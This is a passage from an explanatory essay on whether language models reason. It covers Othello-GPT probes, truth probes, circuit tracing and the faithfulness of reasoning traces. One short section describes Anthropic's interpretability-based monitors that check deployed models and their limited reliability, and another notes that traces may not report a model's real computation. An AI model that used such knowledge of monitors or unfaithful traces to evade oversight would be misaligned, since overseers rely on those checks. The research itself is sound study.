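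Hilary Kornblith, whom Boghossian quotes, gives an even looser account. He contrasts a frog, which will repeatedly swallow birdshot as if it were a fly, with a piping plover. The plover fakes a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned that the animal is harmless. Kornblith regards the plover as reasoning because its representations interact on the basis of their content. Boghossian objects that this account would also count the gloomy man as reasoning, and he is right that it removes the difference between reasoning and association.

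Buckner's lower bound is stricter than this. To meet it, a language model would have to use general procedures that respond to the structure of its representations, and recalling memorised responses would not be enough. The table shows roughly which systems count as reasoning under each account.

| Account | Unconscious inference in people | Animals without language | The map robot | Block's lookup machine |
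|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | No | No | No | No |
| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | Yes | Only with sentence-like representations | Probably not | No |
| Shea's contrast, used as a test | Yes, if the procedure is general | Open | Yes | No |
| Buckner's lower bound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All four exclude the lookup machine, so behaviour alone is not enough to count as reasoning under any of them. Shea's contrast and Buckner's lower bound are the most useful for AI systems, because researchers can investigate whether a procedure is general without first deciding whether a machine can be responsible for anything.

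### Reasoning as search

The search by which Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning runs from an input *x* through the states

*s*₁ = *f*₁(*x*), *s*₂ = *f*₂(*s*₁), …, *s*ₖ = *f*ₖ(*s*ₖ₋₁)

until the stopping condition *H*(*x*, *s*ₖ) = 1 holds. The choice of each function *f* depends on the state just reached. Nwadike and colleagues find the same idea in John Locke, who wrote that when the mind cannot compare two ideas directly, it searches for other ideas that connect them.

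For example, suppose you have 1,000 numbered boxes. Most contain the number of another box, but one contains a key. You open box 1, go to the box it names, and continue until you find the key. Each move, like the decision to stop, depends on what you found in the last box, so nobody can say in advance how many moves it will take.

A language model that has to name the right box in a single pass through its network must find it within a fixed number of layers. If each layer followed one link, a network with 100 layers could follow 100 links. A network could cover more links by first working out where two links lead from every box, then four, then eight, so that ten rounds would cover 1,024 links. But the number of layers stays the same when the list gets longer, and many searches have no known shortcut of this kind.

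Theorists including William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have made this limit precise by comparing a single pass to a threshold circuit of fixed depth. This is a network of simple units, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on, with the same number of layers however long the input is. Nwadike and colleagues report that such a circuit is not expected to solve, in general, problems that need more successive steps as the input grows. A deeper network might still solve a particular problem of this kind.

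A model can get around the limit by writing down intermediate steps, because on each pass it can read what it wrote on earlier ones. In the example, it could look up one box at a time, write down each box's number, and stop when it found the key. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that an idealised model that writes *t*(*n*) tokens for an input of length *n* can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine *t*(*n*) steps. Real models can read only a limited amount of text at once, and they may not use the steps they write. Nwadike and colleagues add that a model that always writes exactly five steps is still limited to problems that can be solved in five steps.

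As a general account of reasoning, this definition is too narrow in one way and too broad in another. It excludes concluding that the streets are wet, which takes one step and no search, although Boghossian treats this as a paradigm of reasoning, as do Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum. It includes a program that alphabetises a list by swapping neighbouring names until none are out of order, because each swap and the decision to stop depend on the current order. Few people would say that the program reasons about the names. Nwadike and colleagues' informal definition describes a search for connections between concepts, which might exclude the program, but their equations do not require the states to represent concepts or anything else. Neither problem matters much for a definition stipulated for evaluating models.

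### Language models as Markov kernels

*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) argues that language models do not reason in the usual sense of thinking logically and systematically. It describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function *κ* that maps each input to a probability distribution over possible outputs. The input *x* is the text the model can currently read, and *κ*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model continues with *y*. The process is "memoryless" because these probabilities depend only on the current text.

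Højer then proposes two measures of how closely a model's outputs follow logic. The first concerns changes to the input that make no logical difference, such as reversing the order of two premises. If *t*(*x*) is the changed text, then for every such change,

*TV*(*κ*(· | *x*), *κ*(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ *ε*

*TV* is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model is given the rain premises and continues "So the streets are" with "wet" 95 per cent of the time, "slippery" 4 per cent and "dry" 1 per cent. With the premises reversed, the figures are 88, 7 and 5 per cent. The distance is half of (0.07 + 0.03 + 0.04), or 0.07, so *ε* must be at least 0.07. If logically irrelevant changes never altered a model's probabilities, its *ε* would be 0.

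The other measure concerns a rule of inference, such as modus ponens. Whenever *y* follows from *x* by the rule,

*κ*(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

In the example, the lower of the two probabilities for "wet" is 0.88, so *δ* must be at least 0.12. If the same model gave "flarn" a probability of only 0.6 in the example with invented words, *δ* would be at least 0.4. That would suggest the model relied partly on what it had learned about rain.

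The measure of rule-following works only when there is a single valid conclusion. From "It is cold and it is raining", we can conclude both that it is cold and that it is raining. A model can't give both continuations a probability above one half, so *δ* would be at least 0.5 even if the model reasoned perfectly. A researcher would have to ask for a particular conclusion or count any valid conclusion as correct.

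Describing a model as a Markov kernel does not rule out that it reasons. A theorem prover running on an ordinary computer is also a Markov kernel, with every probability equal to 0 or 1, because its program and the contents of its memory determine what it does next. The word "memoryless" is also misleading, since a language model's current text can include every step it has written so far. A kernel specifies only which outputs follow which inputs, so a lookup table and a system that applies general rules could have the same kernel. The kernel alone therefore cannot settle whether a system reasons, on any account of reasoning that depends on how the system reaches its conclusions.

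Højer's better argument is that developers train a model to match the text in its data, and nothing in that objective forces the model to be logically consistent. He concludes that any consistency it shows reflects regularities in the data, not logical inference. The premise is plausible, but the conclusion comes close to the redescription fallacy. A network might match text about logic by learning a general rule, as a child might from examples, and only an investigation of the trained network could show whether it had. Small inconsistencies would not prove that it hadn't. If reasoning required *ε* and *δ* to be exactly 0, people would not reason either, because their judgments of arguments are swayed by how believable the conclusions are.

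### Reasoning zombies

Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Position: Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, argue that reasoning requires a valid process and that a correct answer alone is not enough. They call a system a reasoning zombie if its output looks like reasoning but no valid process produced it. Unlike Lowe's "zombie reasoning", the term has nothing to do with consciousness.

They define reasoning as the repeated application of rules to beliefs and evidence. At step *t*, the system's state is

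*S*ₜ = ⟨*B*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *R*ₜ⟩

where *B* stands for its beliefs, *E* for its evidence and *R* for its rules. The system applies one of its rules to its beliefs and any new evidence to get its next beliefs, *B*ₜ₊₁ = *r*(*B*ₜ, *E*ₜ₊₁). Other rules can change the rules themselves. A step is valid if it results from applying one of the system's current rules exactly, "not partially, not approximately, not sometimes". The rules may still concern uncertain matters. Bayes' rule, for example, tells a reasoner exactly how to update a probability.

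"Valid" has an unusual meaning here. A system reasons validly as long as it applies its rules exactly, even if it picked them at random and they do not preserve truth. Lawrence and Maasch call a step sound only if it is valid and everything it starts from is true. They also allow reasoning to be Markovian if each state contains all the information needed for the next step, so Højer's description of language models would not count against calling what the models do reasoning.

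In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) require every step to obey the rules of the problem and the last step to reach the goal. Someone who makes legal moves forever in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, would reason validly according to Lawrence and Maasch but would not meet this definition.

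Utsho and colleagues also suggest that a genuine reasoner should get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, while a system that matches patterns should fail suddenly. Their own arithmetic casts doubt on this test. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A solver that follows the right method but gets each move right only 99.9 per cent of the time will solve the puzzle about 77 per cent of the time with 8 discs, 36 per cent with 10 and less than 2 per cent with 12. It would therefore also seem to fail suddenly.

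This example also shows why Lawrence and Maasch care about exactness, especially where mistakes are dangerous. But if human reasoning had to be exact, anyone who occasionally misapplied a rule would be a problem for the definition. Lawrence and Maasch avoid this problem by making no claims about natural intelligence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum solve it more flexibly by allowing that a mind can have a rule built in even if tiredness or distraction often stops it from following the rule.

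A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as a rule. Lawrence and Maasch allow rules to be learned, and they include functions, policies and decision boundaries. A language model's weights define a function from text to probabilities, which the computer applies exactly at every step, apart from rounding. If that function is the rule, every language model reasons validly, even one with random weights. But if the rule is modus ponens, a model that applies it correctly 95 per cent of the time may not reason at all. Lawrence and Maasch leave it to researchers to specify the rules for each problem and show that the system applies them. Researchers would have to specify the rules before looking at the results, or the triviality problem would return.

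### Does reasoning need a world model?

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) summarises Philip Johnson-Laird's mental models theory, in which people reason by building and manipulating simulations of the world. For example, someone might conclude that the streets are wet by imagining what the rain would do to them. The theory explains why the subject of an argument affects how well people reason about it, which is hard to explain if they only apply rules to the form of sentences. Craik's "small-scale model" belongs to the same tradition.

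There are good reasons to think reasoning doesn't require a world model, however. We can reason about wugs, glips and Shanahan's squirgles without knowing what they are. Lawrence and Maasch hold that a reasoner must have an internal state but need not be able to predict how its environment will change, and they note that some mathematical reasoning has no environment. Shea argues that the important advance over pattern recognition is the ability to apply general procedures, rather than building models as such. For example, a program can use a general procedure to learn which actions bring rewards without representing how those actions lead to their results.

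People may reason about the wugs and glips by building a mental model, as a defender of mental models could argue, with one mark for the torping wug and others for the flarn glips. But such a model represents a situation that the premises describe, not any part of the reasoner's environment, so it isn't a world model in the usual sense.

When a system reasons about its actual surroundings, the two sides may be closer than they seem. Suppose the map robot stored its information as sentences, such as "The lane from A to B is 100 metres long", and deduced its detour from them. Together, the sentences would record which junctions are connected and how far apart they are, so they would preserve the same structure as the map, even though no single sentence resembles one. If the robot's route depends on these sentences, they are a world model in a different format.

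A robot could also reason about the world with much less than a map. Suppose the list robot had one extra instruction, "If the street from A to the house is closed, take the lane to B and go on from there", and a general procedure for applying such instructions. It would get around the road crew by modus ponens. But if the lane were closed as well, it would be stuck at A, while the robot with the map could still work out that it should go back through the depot.

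## Do language models meet the definition?

Language models meet the definition in some tasks, though unevenly. When researchers edit an internal state that they think represents something, the model's answers often change to match the edit, which is good evidence of representation. In a few cases, they have also traced how a model gets from one representation to another. But models rely heavily on narrow rules of thumb, and they sometimes build a representation and then fail to use it.

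### A board game learned from lists of moves

The best-known case is a small language model that learned the board game Othello instead of ordinary text. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, starting with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, but a list of moves records only where each disc was placed.

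In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained this model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received each game as a list of squares and learned to predict the next one. They did not give it the rules or a picture of the board, or tell it which squares were neighbours, such as B4 and C4. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training.

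Memorised games can't explain this. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, so the researchers trained another copy without the games that began with C5, a quarter of all possible games. That copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent error rate of linear probes on an untrained network. Probes with one extra layer were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent on the untrained network.

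The researchers then edited the activations. If E6 held a white disc, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe read E6 as black, and let the network finish its computation. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal, and the network's predictions changed to match the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where remembered games would not help.

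The researchers had to repeat the edit in every later layer, because those layers otherwise partly restored the disc's real colour from information about earlier moves.

These results meet the main conditions for representation. The activations carry information about the board, the network uses that information to choose moves, and when the activations misrepresent a square, the network makes the corresponding mistakes. The remaining doubt was that the successful probes, being nonlinear, might have worked out the board themselves from traces of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how later researchers resolved this. They found that the network records squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe can recover the board.

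Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board someone could guess from the moves without working out which discs change colour, and found that it was about 80 per cent of squares. A linear probe for black and white scored only 74 per cent, so it gave no evidence that the network keeps track of the changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent, which is very good evidence that it does.

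### One algorithm or many local rules

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board using many separate rules, each covering a small part of it. A person following a game from a list of moves would probably apply the same rule everywhere after each move. One of the model's rules is that if a player has put a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be "theirs". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct the mistake.

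The network finds legal moves in a similar way. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs can make a move legal, and individual neurons in just three layers reliably detected about three quarters of these patterns. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves the players had made, which helps because corners are rarely available early in a game. Lin and colleagues doubted that the network also contains a single compact algorithm, but they could not rule it out.

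Readers of the post suggested that Othello-GPT may be unable to work any other way, because the obvious method updates the board up to 60 times in a row and the network has only eight layers. One reader added that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves looks like a long series of local checks when it runs, and that if the checks all happened at once, nobody would see the algorithm behind them.

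The edits work however the network computes the board, so the local rules do not count against the claim that it represents the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) still describes the network as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. But the local rules do matter for the reasoning half of the definition. A rule about A4, B4 and C4 does not apply to the same pattern two rows away, so by Shea's distinction much of what the network does is content-specific.

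In their later paper on defining world models, Li and colleagues accept that Othello-GPT has a model of the board and also relies on brittle rules of thumb. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) cite Othello-GPT as an example of a model that tracks a changing state of the world. They distinguish this from what they call principled understanding, which requires a compact mechanism that connects facts. If Lin and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board but has little principled understanding.

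### Five conditions for general models

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello games. Goldstein and Levinstein test whether general language models such as ChatGPT represent the world, using five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. They conclude that the models meet all five. For each condition, the table gives their main evidence and the most serious doubt.

| Condition | Evidence that models meet it | Main doubt |
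|---|---|---|
| Internal states carry information about the world | Probes can read grammar, places and dates from activations | Some of this is available from the wording of the input |
| The states affect behaviour | Editing activations changes predictions in the expected way | Models ignore some of the information that probes can read |
| The states support familiar patterns of reasoning | Some networks track hidden causes, or develop general methods | Performance is uneven, even on simple variants of a task |
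| The states share the structure of what they represent | GPT-3 relates directions and colours to one another correctly | The match may be with how people use the words |
| A process of selection produced the states | Training keeps weights that reduce errors | Predicting text may select for tracking text |

A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick provides evidence about structure. They gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, grids of zeros containing a single 1, and asked in which direction the 1 lay. After examples that used only some directions, such as north and east, the model could answer questions about south and west. It also answered correctly when the researchers rotated the whole system, so that the words no longer had their usual meanings. Memorised uses of "north" do not easily explain these results, which suggest that the model's representations of the four directions are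 related to one another in the same way as the directions themselves.

In a test of reasoning, Musker and Pavlick told GPT-4 stories about makeshift objects, such as a bundle of cloth on a long stick that someone uses to wipe up a spill. When asked whether the object was a mop, GPT-4's answers, like people's, depended mainly on how it was built and used, and less on why somebody had made it. They were reluctant to conclude that GPT-4 contains a causal model of mops, because they had looked only at its answers. Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, then examined the networks' activations and found that they encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far.

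One weakness of the argument is that the evidence for the five conditions comes from different systems. If a state in one model carries information and a state in another shares the structure of colours, that doesn't show that any single state meets all five conditions. Othello-GPT's representation of the board comes closest. For general models, the case is strongest where researchers have applied several tests to the same state, as they have with grammatical number.

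Goldstein and Levinstein say that the conditions can be met to different degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They leave open whether language models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. AI agents that write software make and carry out long plans, but their users set the goals, each session usually starts with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes in wording can change what the agents do. The definition of thinking does not require desires, so this open question does not affect whether language models meet its first half, representing the world.

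### Probes for truth

A system could represent Paris and France without keeping track of which sentences about them are true. Several research teams have reported that language models do keep track, based on probes that separated true statements from false ones. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) found that some of these probes failed on simple negations.

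Negated sentences help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects something that usually accompanies it. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" may learn to detect truth, or only whether the city and the country belong together. Both methods give the same answers on the training sentences but opposite answers on "Paris is not in France".

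Garg reports figures for different probes, which Marks and Tegmark trained on two Llama-2 models. After training on plain sentences about cities, the probes classified 75 per cent of negated sentences correctly in the smaller model but only 37 per cent in the larger one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would classify none of them correctly, so the larger model's probe probably relied a good deal on that association.

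Probes trained on both plain and negated sentences about cities did much better, scoring 96 and 99 per cent on negated sentences about Spanish translations, a subject absent from their training data. A classifier given only the words of the sentences scored 50 per cent. Both models therefore seem to carry information that tracks truth across subjects, but researchers can miss it if truth is correlated with other features in their examples. These figures don't show whether the models use the information when they answer. In a later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a model could have beliefs because of its internal representations, but they consider the evidence so far inconclusive.

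The wording of the input can also fully explain a probe's high accuracy. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and social status from Llama-2-Chat's activations with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy. Garg found that a classifier that only counted words and letter sequences in the conversations reached 92 to 98 per cent. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written these conversations while playing users with these attributes, and their wording revealed the attributes. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but this experiment could not show that it does.

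The probes of Llama-2 did better on geography in the same comparison. Letter sequences in place names predict the coordinates of places around the world with an *R*² of 0.61, perhaps because spelling often reveals the language. The probes explained 63 to 77 per cent of the variation that the letter sequences did not. For places within New York City, however, the probes did no better than the letter sequences.

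### Maps that a model builds from its prompt

Othello-GPT acquired its representation of the board during training. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) argues that using such a representation is different from being able to acquire new ones after training. The computer scientist Andrew Ng took the Othello results as support for the view that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. The paper accepts that the results are relevant to this view, but argues that they do not show that a trained model can discover arbitrary new rules.

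Researchers have tested this with grids defined only by the prompt. They assign unrelated words to the positions on a grid and give the model a long list of these words, produced by wandering from each position to a neighbouring one. As the list gets longer, words that are neighbours on the grid come to have similar activations. The model has in effect built a map of the grid from the prompt, since the grid was not in its training data.

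Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use such a map. Several open models reliably chose a neighbouring word when they only had to continue the list. The models did much worse when the list was in a user's message and they had to begin a reply before naming the next word, although their activations mirrored the grid just as well.

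In a harder task, models were given examples of words paired with the words two steps below them on the grid, then had to apply the same rule to a new word. On a grid of 16 words, the open models were right about 40 per cent of the time. When the prompt instead listed every word's coordinates, some of them exceeded 75 per cent, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. Lepori and colleagues concluded that the maps were largely "inert".

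They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models have replaced both, so the result may not hold for the best current systems.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (September 2026), Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues got models to make more use of their maps by starting the prompt with complete worked puzzles, each with the words in different places. Nine models improved. In the models that the researchers probed, the map was equally good with or without the examples, so a better map doesn't explain the improvement.

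With worked examples, the map occupied a different set of directions in the activations. Erasing it also harmed the answers more, relative to erasing random directions, than it did without examples. Matsutani and colleagues say that the models used the map more but still only partially, and that some of the improvement came from shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely words.

The definition can handle this case, but its answer may depend on the prompt. A representation has to guide what the system does, so the same pattern of activations may represent the grid in one prompt and be unused information in another. A model that doesn't use its map is like the delivery robot that has a full map in memory but no way to search it.

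### Tracing steps inside a network

The clearest evidence of general procedures comes from small networks. Goldstein and Levinstein describe one that Nanda and colleagues trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, in which adding nine hours to eight o'clock gives five o'clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After much more training, it developed a general method that places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. It then lost the memorised answers. The training objective stayed the same throughout, so no one could have worked out from the objective alone whether the network was using memorised answers or the general method.

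Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied something closer to following an argument. They trained a network on short programs such as this one:

*m* = 7, *k* = 2, *y* = *m*, *p* = *k*, *z* = *y*

To give the value of *z*, the network has to trace *z* to *y*, *y* to *m* and *m* to 7, while ignoring *k* and *p*. The chains were up to four steps long. During training, the network at first output random numbers, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and eventually learned to follow the chains. By intervening on the network, the researchers found that attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, passed information from one line to another, and that the activations served as a memory for looking up each variable.

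This procedure does not depend on which letters and numbers the program contains, so it passes Shea's test. It also meets Buckner's lower bound for inference, if the activations count as representing the variables. But the network was trained only on these programs, so the study shows that this kind of network can develop such a mechanism but does not show that a chatbot has one.

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) studied how models trained on ordinary text complete arguments of the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are …" The correct ending is C, but a model could wrongly answer B because it has appeared twice. They found a circuit, a group of components that work together on a task, that suppresses B and so leaves C as the answer. The circuit did not depend on what the terms meant. But other attention heads added what the model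 had learned about the world, which could override the circuit when it conflicted with the logic.

The circuit explained the models' answers only for forms of argument that the models got right at least 60 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues deny that it amounts to an abstract rule of logic. Under Lawrence and Maasch's strict account of reasoning, interference from world knowledge would disqualify the model, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account allows for such lapses.

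In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a direct path from "Dallas" to the correct answer, "Austin", two words that often occur together in text. They also found an intermediate representation of Texas. When they replaced it with the corresponding representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento".

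The replacement shows that the later step finds the capital of whatever state it receives. The experiment can't exclude the possibility that the model only associates the combination of "Texas" and "capital" with "Austin". But the order of the steps depends on how their contents are related, since Dallas matters only because it is in Texas, and the model combined two facts to answer a question that neither answers alone. On less demanding accounts of reasoning, this is a good candidate for a short inference.

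The same study found signs of planning. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, states for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes this as representing a goal ahead of time and using it to shape the words leading up to it. Goldstein and Levinstein also report that many of the same states were active for a concept in English, French and Chinese, with separate mechanisms for producing each language. A state that represented only an English word probably would not be active in all three.

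Such studies explain only a small part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The method also replaces parts of the model with a more readable approximation, which can miss some of what the original computes.

### What behaviour can show

Current models can do far more than researchers have explained by tracing the computations inside them. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The release included a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs line by line. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI released a computer-checked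 proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, a central theory in particle physics, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.

These proofs were new, so the models can't have looked them up the way Block's machine looks up its replies. Blind search is also implausible, because the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. The models must have narrowed the search to promising steps, using a process that worked well on ideas that were not in the training data. This is strong evidence against the view that language models only repeat what people have written.

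But Lean checks only the proof, not how the model found it. A valid proof might come from a model that applies general rules at each step, or from one that guesses by association and discards whatever fails a check. The second process would still be a search in Nwadike and colleagues' sense, since each attempt depends on the results so far, but it might follow logic mostly because of the checking. Mathematicians also guess and check, so this would hardly disqualify it as reasoning, but the reasoning would belong to the whole process rather than to each step the model proposes.

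A model's skill at mathematical proofs is also a poor guide to how it handles simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy but that at least one model had already got wrong. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. But when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it and its close variants correctly on every try, the five averaged only 86 per cent.

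A model that solves a problem once and then fails a close variant may still have reasoned about it. A model that applied a sound general method but made a random slip in 3 per cent of its answers would get five answers in a row right only about 86 per cent of the time. A model using a collection of narrow rules could get the same score, so we cannot tell the two apart from averages alone. We would also need to know whether the errors occur at random or whether a particular change of wording repeatedly causes them.

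Most of the errors may also have little to do with reasoning. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with questions in text. A model that misreads a picture may still reason well from its false representation, as the delivery robot does when its map includes a demolished bridge.

Behaviour can therefore rule out some processes, such as lookup, and make others more or less likely. It cannot show by itself that a model represented the things its answer was about, or that it reached the answer because of how those things were related. It also cannot prove that the model didn't do this, since a system with a general procedure may apply it unreliably.

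### How far researchers can read a model

How well we can test whether a model meets the definition depends on how well we can examine its internals. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how its models work internally, would shift its main aim from explaining neural networks completely to safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult to obtain.

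Lindsey was more optimistic about translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses monitors built on tools that do this to check models in use, although the team does not consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defence. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a related method called activation oracles, in which researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English.

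These tools could make it much quicker to form hypotheses about what a model represents, but they raise the same worry as elaborate probes. A translator that is itself a language model might recognise the prompt's topic from the activations and write a plausible story about what the other model is doing. To check for this, researchers can compare its descriptions with those of a translator that sees only the prompt. They can then edit the state it describes and see whether the model's answer changes in the way the description implies. Researchers tested the board representation in Othello-GPT by making this kind of edit.

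## Is the text a model writes before answering its thinking?

By this definition, the text a model writes before answering is part of its thinking if the model uses it to represent the problem and work out later steps. The text often doesn't accurately report how the model reached its answer, but the definition doesn't require it to.

AI companies routinely call the text a model writes before answering "thinking". In Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, says the model has room to "think deeply and generate hundreds of thousands of tokens". In IBM's guide *What is a reasoning model?*, Bergmann also writes that reasoning models spend time "thinking", but warns that terms like "thought process" are "more convenient than literal".

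Calling a reasoning trace "thinking" suggests three separate claims: that writing it helps the model answer correctly, that its contents help cause the answer, and that it reports what happened inside the model. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that traces improve results but may not reflect what goes on inside the model, and that much of the text can be removed.

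### How a trace can cause an answer without explaining it

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word in between. They would write down the results they needed next, but not every calculation, and they might use abbreviations nobody else understood. A model is similarly constrained, because only the text carries over from one pass to the next. Computers store some activations from earlier passes to save time, but the network could recompute them from the text, so they carry no extra information.

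Levy and colleagues illustrate the difference between a cause and an explanation with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14. To get the next number, you multiply each number in the list by the one in the same position of the reversed list, then add the products: 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1 = 42. Every number in the list is needed to compute 42, but someone who saw only the list would not know how to compute it.

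A researcher can test whether a step affects the answer by changing the step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. If she changes the 5 to a 6, the next number should be 44. But a step can affect the answer without meaning what it seems to mean. Levy and colleagues imagine a process that adds 10 to every number it writes and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one, so that its list is 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. Changing the 15 to a 16 would still change the final answer from 42 to 44, but someone who applied the same rule to the numbers as written would expect 1,024.

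Nwadike and colleagues recommend this kind of test for language models. They call a trace faithful if it reflects the information the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. A model could write a valid proof unrelated to how it found the answer, or a faithful record of invalid reasoning.

Many steps in real traces seem to have little effect. Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answers to maths questions. However, when a step is altered, a model might give the same answer because it has detected the error. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence about whether the step matters than an answer that changes as predicted.

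A trace can help even if it contains no intermediate results. In a 2024 study at New York University, strings of dots could replace a readable trace. Each extra token lets the network do slightly more computation, whatever the token is.

### The case against calling it thinking

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue that calling traces "thinking" misleads users and researchers. Text that resembles human working looks trustworthy. In an experiment, seeing a trace or a summary of one made people who could not check the answers more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right.

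Kambhampati and colleagues argue that researchers are tempted to treat a long trace as a sign of hard thinking, or the word "aha" as a sign of sudden insight. The developers of DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, highlighted such an "aha moment". Kambhampati and colleagues object that the only difference between the network's passes before and after the "aha" is one more token in its input. That is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside the network, though one token can still affect everything the model writes next.

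They accept that traces improve answers and do not object to researchers studying how. But they deny that users can rely on a trace as a logical route to the answer.

Much of their evidence comes from mazes, because a program can check every step of a maze search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to find paths on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces logged each square considered by A*, a standard search method that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance left.

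Some models learned from 500,000 mazes, each with its correct trace and solution. For others, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze had the right solution but the trace of a search through a different maze. The table shows how often the models found a legal path to the goal.

| Mazes in training | Mazes in the test | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
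| Corridors without loops | Same type | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same type | Not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | Not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were solving, yet they did better in all four comparisons. Accuracy fell when only a small share of the traces were swapped, but recovered as the share approached 100 per cent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from a consistent pattern in the traces rather than from their meaning.

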